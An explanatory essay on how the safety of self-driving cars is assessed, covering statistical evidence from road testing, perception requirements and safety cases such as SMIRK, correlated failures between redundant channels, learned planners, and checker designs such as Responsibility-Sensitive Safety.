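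*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. The assessor starts with the engineering goal, which is the death rate that the developers aimed for. In the paper's example, this is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers in 2013. The assessor then states how confident they are, before any road testing, that the vehicle meets this goal (90% in the example). The assessor also sets a lower limit that no vehicle can beat, because tyres burst and engines fail (10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile in the example).

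Infinitely many distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst distribution has only two points. As long as nobody has died, it places the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe vehicle is hardest to detect by driving it.

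Each clean mile then shifts some weight from the unsafe point to the safe one. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is

0.9 × (1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the goal and p the human rate. It reaches 95% at 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal needs 476 million.

The saving comes almost entirely from the prior belief. A vehicle at the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with 47% for the slightly unsafe vehicle. A trial without a death is therefore only about twice as likely with the safer vehicle, which is just enough to raise prior odds of 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. Assessors who cannot justify the prior odds learn little from the trial.

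Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. It would contain no machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional means. This approach is harder where the layer that checks the driving is AI-based, as in Waymo's design. No amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no degree of belief in any lower rate.

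One death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the classical calculation requires about 435 million. The increase is so large because the worst distribution now places the good vehicle at the floor, where a death is practically impossible, so the death counts heavily against the vehicle being good. The result also depends on the floor, which is hard to estimate. With a floor of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the requirement would be about 0.9 billion miles.

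In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extend this method and show that even it can be too optimistic when the records lack detail. They consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt the driving software and can fail either by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 10¹² correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who takes the type of mistake into account needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed. If the prior evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor would never make that type of mistake, no number of correct decisions is enough.

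### Miles that are not alike

All these calculations treat every mile as equally informative and independent of the others. Deaths are not independent, because one crash can kill several people, so it is better to count fatal crashes. Crashes can also cluster, because every car in a fleet may share the same flaw. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for correlation by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous test failed.

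In Salako and Muhammad's worst-case model, an assessor with any doubt about independence becomes more confident at first as the clean record grows, but that confidence eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run could mean only that the system has been driving in easy conditions.

The surroundings also have to stay the same, because a fleet's failure rate may change when it moves to another city. Even within one city, an average can hide a weakness. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the ODD into situations, such as combinations of weather and lighting, estimate a learned component's failure rate in each, and weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. When they tried this on an object detector trained on driving images, they found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled rate had hidden.

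However, dividing the data by situation leaves less evidence for each one. If 1% of a fleet's driving takes place in heavy rain at night, 30 million hours without a death include only 300,000 in those conditions. The upper bound for rainy nights is then 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, 100 times the bound for the whole fleet.

### What an update does to the evidence

The calculations also assume that the software stays the same, which it rarely does for long. The fleet of 10,000 vehicles drives about 4.2 million hours a month. If the company releases new software every month and counts only the hours on the current version, a month without deaths gives an upper bound of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is seven times the target, and the bound will be no better after ten years. If the company instead counts all hours since launch, the bound keeps falling, but it describes a mixture of versions,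 most of which are no longer in use.

Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 why the record of an old version of software does not simply carry over to a new one. A bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, and they thought that only running the software for a long time afterwards could give confidence that a fix had introduced no new fault. Retraining makes the problem worse because it can change any part of a network's behaviour.

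Zhao and colleagues propose carrying over part of the old evidence. The assessor also states a numerical confidence that the new version, B, is no worse than the old one, A. Suppose A has driven 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A needed only 69 million miles, fewer than the last figure, because the assessor was 90% confident that A met the engineering goal. The assessor has stated no such confidence about B. More driving with A can even make B's target harder to prove. Beyond a certain point, the worst-case explanation for A's spotless record is that A was exceptionally good, in which case B could be worse than A and unsafe.

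The method is sound, but the company still has to justify the 99%. It might point to its history of harmless updates. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, an observer with no other information would need to see 98 harmless updates in a row before putting the chance of another at 99%. The company would also have to know that none of the 98 had raised the death rate, and a month of driving is not enough to establish that. Simulation and regression tests, in which the new version repeats scenes that the old one handled, give better support for the figure, but both cover only the scenes that somebody thought to include.

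Salako and Muhammad also point to work by Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Strigini and others that uses a system's operating record before a change to support claims about its safety afterwards. One version relies on prior confidence that the software contains no faults. That confidence may be reasonable for a small emergency-stop program, but hardly for a driving system built with machine learning.

Developers could instead extrapolate from the trend across versions. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to Waymo's disengagements (moments when a human test driver takes over) over 51 months of software updates. They found the models promising for planning further tests, but in their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues reject them for safety decisions. A downward trend shows that past updates helped on average,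 but the company has to decide whether the latest one is safe. If that update made the car dangerous, the forecast would not change until the failures began.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini start from how companies actually expand, a few cars at a time. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that they consider this "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable, because safety claims have a non-negligible probability of being wrong. At each stage, their method calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of getting through the next limited period without a failure, and the company expands as failure-free driving accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini's simpler formula shows why small steps help. After a million hours without a failure, it gives a 95% chance of getting through the next 50,000 hours without one, but only a 50% chance for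 the next million.

Staged release suits learned software better than the other proposals because it does not require anyone to show in advance that an update is harmless. However, the first people to share the road with each new version bear a risk that nobody has yet measured.

### Predicting deaths from minor crashes

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing test driving and found none that could fully replace it. One tempting shortcut is to measure common, minor events and calculate the rare, severe ones from them:

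deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

The US figures that Kalra and Paddock used include one death for every 174 reported crashes. A few million miles of driving is enough to establish a fleet's crash rate. If the fleet crashes half as often as human drivers and its crashes are no deadlier than theirs, the formula predicts half as many deaths.

The fleet would have to prove that as well. By the rule of three, showing that at most one crash in 174 is fatal takes about 523 crashes without a death. At the human crash rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to have that many crashes, the same distance RAND gives for measuring deaths directly. The shortcut therefore reduces the driving needed only if the number of deaths per crash comes from another source.

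Borrowing the ratio of deaths to crashes from human drivers is risky. A cautious ADS might mostly get hit from behind at low speed, so the human ratio would overstate its deaths. Another ADS might drive smoothly for years, then fail to recognise an overturned lorry and hit it at full speed, without a series of minor crashes beforehand. Researchers can improve the estimate by using impact speeds to work out how likely each crash was to be fatal, but only for the kinds of crash that have already happened. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running, which is too rare to give much warning.

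Disengagements are an even weaker predictor. Zhao and colleagues note that test drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so the count can fall while the risk stays the same or grows. Publishing the count gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements without reducing the risk. Near misses are still useful for finding faults, and a sudden rise in them after an update is a good reason to halt the rollout before anyone dies.

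## How learned perception is argued to be safe

A developer who cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving can assign each part of the ADS a share of the permitted risk and try to show that each part stays within its share. For perception, this means converting a limit on deaths per hour into a limit on how often the software may miss a person.

### From deaths per hour to missed pedestrians

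Suppose that a robotaxi developer adopts the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and allots a tenth of it, 10⁻⁸, to pedestrians whom the software fails to detect. Each hour the car encounters ten pedestrians whom it would hit if it did not react, and one in ten of those it misses would die. (All these figures are invented.) Then

deaths per hour = encounters per hour × misses per encounter × deaths per miss

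10⁻⁸ = 10 × m × 0.1, which gives m = 10⁻⁸

The software may therefore miss at most one pedestrian in 100 million. No detector is nearly that accurate on a single image, but a car's cameras record each pedestrian in many frames. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car crashes only if it misses ten frames in a row, the chance of a crash depends almost entirely on how likely one miss is to follow another.

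| Chance of missing the next frame after a miss | Chance of missing all ten |
|---|---|
| 1% (frames are independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 22% | About 10⁻⁸ |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% (errors persist) | 10⁻² |

A 1% miss rate can beat the requirement by a factor of a trillion if misses are independent from frame to frame, or fall short of it by a factor of a million if they persist. Real detectors are somewhere in between, but there is good reason to expect misses to persist. Successive frames, a tenth of a second apart, show the same person in the same clothes and light, so a network that fails to recognise the person in one frame will often fail in the next. Rule-based checks on the planner, covered in the next section, help little if they rely on the same list of detected objects.

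### Five seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's output in its 2019 report on the crash. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph, with ample distance to stop.

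Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her either as stationary or as moving along the next lane. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

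The probable cause, according to the Board, was that the safety driver was looking at a phone instead of the road. The Board also blamed Uber's inadequate safety management. The crash shows how a perception error can persist. The software got the pedestrian's path wrong for nearly all of the 5.6 seconds, or 56 frames at ten frames a second, because she remained where the designers had expected no one. The system would have scored well on a test that checked only whether the sensors had found an object. Conventional code was also partly at fault, since a programmer had decided what would happen to an object's history when its class changed.

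### Why a good benchmark score says little

Standard benchmarks for object detectors score single images, so they do not measure whether a detector keeps missing the same person from one frame to the next. They also give every labelled person the same weight. A detector that misses ten people out of a thousand, all on a distant pavement, gets the same score as one that misses ten people stepping off the kerb, though only the second is dangerous.

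Safety-weighted metrics try to correct this by counting each miss according to the harm it could do:

weighted miss rate = sum of the weights of the missed people ÷ sum of the weights of all the people

The weight might depend on distance, on the time left before a collision, or on whether the car could reach the person at all. Philion, Kar and Fidler instead run a planner twice in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), once with the detector's output and once with the true positions of all objects, and measure how far the planned trajectories differ. A miss that would not change the driving therefore has almost no effect on the score.

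These metrics are better than plain accuracy for choosing between detectors, but they do not give a crash rate. The weights depend on assumptions about the planner, so a new planner may need different weights. An average over frames, even a weighted one, also does not show whether errors persist from one frame to the next. To compare a detector with the limit of 10⁻⁸, the developer has to count failures per encounter.

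### Multiplying two channels

A second set of sensors appears to make the limit of 10⁻⁸ much easier to meet and to demonstrate. As an earlier section showed, if two channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and fail independently, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters, which just meets the limit. By the rule of three, demonstrating each channel's miss rate takes 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 3,000 hours at ten encounters an hour. Demonstrating 10⁻⁸ directly would take 300 million encounters, or 30 million hours.

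Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has based its argument for perception on this multiplication. It developed one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each of which produces its own complete model of the surroundings. Waymo's first model, by contrast, fuses data from cameras, radar and lidar, so it has no separate channels with failure rates to multiply.

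Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye set out the mathematics in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They do not assume complete independence. They require only that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independence would predict:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

The argument therefore depends on the size of c. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, the joint rate is about 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, so c is about 100 and the system misses its target by the same factor. Such causes are easy to find. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor, and heavy rain degrades both cameras and lidar. Developers may train both channels on labels that the same people drew, using the same definition of a pedestrian. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected Herzberg, but the error arose in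 software that used the output of both.

Two channels can fail together even without a shared defect, simply because some encounters are harder than others. Suppose that one encounter in a thousand is hard, that each channel misses a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither ever misses an easy one. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 10⁻⁴. But even if the two fail independently within the hard encounters, the joint rate is

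0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

which is a thousand times the rate that multiplying the averages gives. Software engineers found a similar effect long ago. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Measuring c takes about as much driving as measuring the joint failure rate. To show that at most one camera failure in 10,000 coincides with a radar-lidar failure, a developer needs to observe about 30,000 camera failures without a coinciding radar-lidar failure. At one camera failure per 10,000 encounters, that again takes 300 million encounters. Engineers can speed this up by collecting scenes in which the camera fails and testing the radar-lidar channel on them, but only for the kinds of failure they already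 know about.

The European guidance on splitting a target has the same weakness, because Ciuffo and colleagues do not quantify how much independence the split needs. They describe the split as one of three ways to demonstrate an acceptable residual risk, and the only one that relies entirely on real-world testing. They do recommend combining the numerical results with qualitative arguments, and they warn that adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the cases that matter arise in rare conditions.

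Redundancy also forces a trade-off between missed pedestrians and needless braking. If the car brakes whenever either of two channels reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but acts on the false alarms of both. Requiring both channels to agree reduces needless braking, but the car then misses every pedestrian that either channel misses. A third channel and a majority vote ease the trade-off, but the vote fails whenever two channels make the same mistake.

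### Writing the requirement

Besides multiplying the failure rates of the channels, the developer must justify each rate. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the best-known method for doing this, which was developed at the University of York. AMLAS is guidance rather than an industry specification like ISO/PAS 8800, which a later section covers. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the vehicle, writing its requirements, assembling data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage supplies a template argument with blanks, which the developer fills in with claims and evidence about the particular component.

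Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate the early stages on a stop-sign detector. They start with the number of signs a careful and competent human driver would miss per 1,000 miles. They then use the number of signs the car will pass, the number of frames that will show each sign and the car's stopping distance to derive three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

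They then translate all three into a single benchmark measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This must hold across ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed values make 1,728 combinations of conditions.

The method addresses the right questions, but the example does not show how misses per 1,000 miles were converted into 95% of frames. The 95% figure also does not specify whether the missed frames are scattered or consecutive. At ten frames a second, the limit on false detections would allow a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average, so later software has to filter the output. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify translating the requirements into average precision, which is necessary because a single score can hide poor performance on one requirement behind good performance on another.

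Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, supplies the missing arithmetic for an aircraft. The system warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Because the pilots are watching for signs too, the target is fairly loose, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent, then

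P(failure) = sum over k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images the network misses. The target allows p to be about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would thus be good enough.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but defends assuming independence when writing the requirement, provided that nobody relies on it when testing. If every miss persisted through all 12 images, a network with p = 0.1 would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. The tester therefore also has to check the original target, which takes about 15,000 independent encounters with signs without a failure. That is feasible for this system, but the robotaxi's limit of 10⁻⁸ would require 20,000 times as many encounters.

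### SMIRK, a complete case for a small system

Companies seldom publish their full safety cases, but there is a public one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe building the system in Sweden and applying all six stages of AMLAS, which produced 34 documents and other items of evidence. SMIRK assists a human driver rather than replacing one. Its ODD is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

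Radar first detects an object that the car will reach within four seconds. A learned detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data. The car brakes if the learned detector finds a pedestrian and the anomaly detector does not reject the image.

The argument begins with two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. Borg and colleagues considered a miss highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, but needless braking hardly controllable. A driverless car would need a different assessment, because it has no driver to correct a miss. Under the resulting requirements, the pedestrian-detection component may miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 metres and produce false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it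 may miss a pedestrian no more than once. They adapted most of these requirements from earlier research and took one threshold, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that this threshold worked for SMIRK, but did not derive it from a limit on deaths.

At the data stage of AMLAS, developers check whether the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The team generated 4,928 scenarios in which one of eight human figures walks or runs near the road, and another 100 with cones, cubes and other shapes. It trained the detector on three of the figures and tested it on others. The simulator labels every image automatically, which removes most labelling errors. However, its scenes contain only what someone has scripted, so the detector had very little training in distinguishing people from the clutter of a real roadside. All the children are boys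 and all the road workers are men, because the simulator had no girls or female road workers.

Training involves a trade-off between the two hazards. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and raising the score needed for a detection reduces false detections but increases misses. The team chose a threshold of 0.448 to meet the limit on false detections in the development data, and recorded this and other decisions for the safety case.

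Engineers who had not helped train the component then verified it on 208,884 new images. The detector alone missed the pedestrian in 0.18% of images within 50 metres, but it had false detections in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, twice the limit. Adding the anomaly detector reduced false detections to 0.015% but raised misses to about 3.2%. Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements.

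The published counts show that the detector's misses were not independent, even in this simple setting. If they had been, at the detector's average miss rate within 80 metres, there would have been about three five-frame sequences with two or more misses, but there were 201. With the anomaly detector added, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses. The team compared this with a limit of 3%, although the requirement as written allows only 1%.

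The extra misses were also very unevenly spread. The verification images showed a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker, perhaps because his work clothes looked least like anything in the training data. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the images within 50 metres. If so, the component missed him in about 8% of those images, which is above the 7% limit that it meets on average. Borg and colleagues analysed the children separately and found the results within the limits, but reported no such analysis for the worker.

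In another group of images, the edge of the picture cut off part of the pedestrian, and the detector alone missed 16% of these pedestrians. People often look like this when they first come into view near the car. The group had only 1,031 images, so it barely affects the benchmark average.

For deployment, the team ran the whole system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant child, occurred at least once. It then repeated them with slightly altered values. SMIRK braked every time, but in two of the original 25 encounters the car still hit the pedestrian, once at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. The pedestrians in those two encounters had started only 15 and 20 metres away, and both encounters counted as passes because the requirement was to brake. Even if the 50 runs had been a random sample of real encounters,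 they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of them.

The anomaly detector serves as the monitor during operation. Once it rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it regardless of later frames, so a construction worker rejected by mistake stays rejected for the whole encounter. The car does not brake for rejected objects and leaves the decision to the driver. That may be defensible in a driver aid, but a driverless car would have to slow down for an object it could not identify. The team switched the detector off for objects within ten metres because it was too unreliable at close range.

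SMIRK demonstrates a method, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should put it in a real vehicle. Its safety case is valuable largely because outsiders can check it. A reader who saw only the conclusion that the component met its requirements could not have found the problem with the construction worker.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and not fully covering systems that learn or adapt in use. Paterson and colleagues say they focus mainly on conventional networks, not generative AI, so the method does not obviously fit a vision-language model such as Waymo's. Other researchers are extending it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to software that learns by trial and error, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists trajectory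 prediction in Baidu's open-source driving software among the applications of AMLAS and similar methods.

### Guarantees that hold under stated assumptions

SMIRK's requirements hold only for upright pedestrians in clear daylight. An assume-guarantee contract makes such conditions an explicit part of the argument. The developer of a component guarantees a level of performance under stated assumptions, and someone else has to ensure that those assumptions hold. Simon Burton and colleagues developed this approach for learned driving functions, using pedestrian detection as an example.

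Suppose that a detector guarantees to miss at most one pedestrian in a billion encounters if the lens is clean and the person is upright. The guarantee covers nothing else, so in the worst case the detector misses everyone for whom an assumption fails:

P(miss) ≤ P(miss when the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption fails)

If one pedestrian in 100,000 is sitting or lying on the road, the bound is about 10⁻⁵, and making the detector better at spotting upright people will not lower it. The developer has to train the detector on people in other postures or give the car another way to notice them. Engineers can use a contract of this kind to see where the remaining risk is, but it does not reveal assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

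Herd and colleagues turn each of their situation-by-situation estimates, introduced in the previous section, into a guarantee. They record how much evidence supports it and update it as evidence comes in from the road. On a set of labelled driving images, their detector found 65% of nearly 25,000 people, but only five of the 22 who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. They estimate the detection rate in those conditions at 25%, with a range of 22% to 28% depending on what the assessor believed beforehand. Those 22 people made up less than 0.1% of the total, so they had almost no effect on the average.

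When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, the overall estimate was still 65%, but its uncertainty score was 21 times as high as when they pooled all the data. An engineer could respond by excluding fog from the ODD or by collecting more foggy images. The method also depends on recording the conditions correctly. When the researchers deliberately labeled some clear-weather results as fog, the detector appeared to perform better in fog than it actually did.

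Within each situation, the method still treats every detection as an independent trial with a constant chance of success. But fog at dawn may be thick or thin, and the detector can miss several people in one foggy image for the same reason. The test used separate labelled images, so it could not measure how long a miss would last as a car approached. Herd and colleagues have so far tested contracts only for single components, and they leave connecting a perception contract to one for the planner to future work.

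## How learned planning and end-to-end driving are argued to be safe

People can label images to check a limit on missed pedestrians, because either someone was on the road or not. Planning has no comparable set of correct answers, since two competent drivers might choose differently and both be right. Whether a car should pull out in front of a van depends on what the van's driver will do next. That depends partly on the car, because a driver who sees it edging out may brake, hold speed or accelerate to close the gap.

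The car's choices also determine what it encounters next, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based much of the argument in their 2017 paper for Mobileye on this point. Engineers can test a new detector on old recordings because the detector hardly affects what the cameras see. But if a new planner brakes where the old one did not, the rest of the recording shows a situation that would not have happened. They conclude that every change to the planning software requires new road data, roughly 30 billion miles each time for their target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

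### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

In imitation learning, engineers record human drivers and train a network to produce the trajectory that the driver took. The network therefore learns only from situations that human drivers got into. If a planner steers half a degree off course at 72 km/h, the car drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres a second. With 80 centimetres to spare on each side, it crosses the lane marking within five seconds. Human drivers rarely drift like this, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the planner's next output is more likely to be wrong than its first.

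The errors can accumulate quickly. If the planner errs with a small probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error, the expected number of bad steps in a drive of T steps is about

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε × T² ÷ 2

In the worst case, a planner trained to copy human drivers makes a hundred times as many mistakes on a drive ten times as long. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved this kind of bound in 2010. Real planners recover from many errors, but the bound explains why an error rate measured on recordings does not convert into an error rate on the road. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that even a perfect copy may drive badly, because the demonstrations include the drivers' own mistakes.

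*Sequence of Expert* (2025) compares imitation planners in two ways: open loop, where the planner's output is only compared with a recording, and closed loop, where the planner controls the car and its actions affect the situations it faces next. In the experiments, the planners that imitated best were often not the ones that drove best. Imitation scores improved steadily during training while driving scores fluctuated, and the models differed in which difficult cases they handled well.

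Imitation can also fail in a subtler way, known as causal confusion. A driver who brakes for a red light was usually braking a moment earlier too. A network that receives the car's own speed and acceleration can therefore score well by continuing whatever the car is already doing, without learning to respond to the light. *DriveMLP* (2026) gives the example of a planner whose closed-loop performance fell by nearly 10 percentage points when it received more information about the car's own state.

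One remedy is to let the planner drive, have an expert label what it should have done in each unfamiliar situation, and retrain it on those labels. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that the manual labelling limits how far this method can scale.

Reinforcement learning trains the planner with a score instead of an expert's example. The planner tries out actions in a simulator, gaining points for progress and losing them for collisions or harsh braking. Its training therefore includes recovering from its own mistakes. *DriveMLP* trains a small network this way and finds it substantially more robust to disturbed actions than the leading imitation planners.

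The weak point is the planner's score, which engineers usually write by hand. Suppose that a planner gains one point for each second it saves and loses 100,000 for a collision. Taking a gap that saves five seconds then raises its expected score unless the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 20,000. That threshold follows from two numbers that an engineer may have adjusted to stop the car hesitating at junctions, and it isn't in the safety requirements. A safety case should therefore treat the score as part of the specification. Rare collisions are also hard to learn from, because the planner may attempt a risky manoeuvre tens of thousands of times before it collides and loses points.

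The planner also learns whatever the simulator gets wrong. In *DriveMLP*'s simulator, other road users replay recorded movements and do not react. Waymo simulates traffic that reacts, but if the simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones, the planner will learn to push into gaps in traffic.

Waymo scores its planner with an AI "Critic", which the company says keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework". However, Waymo derives the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model represents a situation wrongly, the planner may drive badly in it, the simulator may depict it inaccurately and the Critic may give the bad driving a good score.

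### A simple checker around a complicated planner

Developers can't show that a learned planner always proposes a safe trajectory, so many of them base their safety argument on a simpler program, the checker, placed between the planner and the controls. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds, and the checker tests it against fixed limits. The car follows the trajectory if it passes and otherwise switches to a fallback, such as braking in its lane. Control engineers have used this design, called the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s.

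The numerical argument is a multiplication:

dangerous trajectories followed per hour = dangerous proposals per hour × share that the checker misses

If a planner makes one dangerous proposal every 1,000 hours and a checker misses one in 10,000 of them, the two together would lead the car into danger once in ten million hours. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, can measure the planner's rate because it would produce about one dangerous proposal a day. Retraining the planner invalidates the results of earlier test driving but not a proof about the checker.

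Measuring how reliably the checker catches dangerous proposals is harder. By the rule of three, the developer needs to see it catch 30,000 of them without a miss, which would take 82 years at one a day. Engineers can test the checker with artificial proposals, but those may not resemble the planner's real mistakes.

The multiplication also assumes that the checker's misses are independent of the planner's errors. As with redundant sensors, a shared blind spot makes this assumption false. For example, a checker that uses the planner's list of objects will approve a path through a pedestrian who is not on the list. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but according to its 2025 description, the model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and the layer becomes less independent the more it relies on those signals.

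A trajectory can be free of collisions for three seconds and still leave the car where braking can't prevent a crash. The checker therefore has to reject any trajectory that doesn't leave the car a safe way to avoid a collision afterwards. But it can't reject every doubtful trajectory, because a car that keeps braking for no visible reason endangers the traffic behind it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

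The best-known set of rules for such a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in the same 2017 paper. It starts from the legal duty of care, which is the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash. No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing to stop the cars around it from hitting it.

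RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. The first rule leads to a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = [v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2b₂)]₊

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
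|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe distance between the two cars | To be calculated |
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Most that the rear car may accelerate during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| b₁ | Least that the rear car will brake afterwards | 5 m/s² |
| b₂ | Hardest braking that the rear car expects of the front car | 8 m/s² |
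| [ ]₊ | The value in brackets, or zero if it is negative | |

The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can subtract because the front car keeps moving while it brakes. With the example values, chosen here for illustration,

d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29.4 metres

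or a gap of about a second and a half.

Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d, and the rear car must then make a proper response. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a, and after that it must brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof works by induction. The gap is safe when the car sets off. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the proper response ends in a safe gap or a standstill without contact, and the same reasoning applies the next time, so the checker never has to predict the whole drive.

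RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. With several cars nearby, the checker calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest, which keeps the computation small. This works when all lanes run parallel, but at junctions the limits for cars on different routes can conflict, so RSS needs further rules about priority.

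Other researchers have checked part of the mathematics by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, and proves that they prevent collisions. It then compiles the model into code while preserving the proof.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem holds if the car measures speeds and distances correctly, its brakes deliver at least b₁, and the car in front neither reverses nor brakes harder than b₂. If the front driver in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that starts from the minimum distance and does no better than its stated limits will hit the front car at about 25 km/h. The front car would stop even faster if it ran into a stationary lorry.

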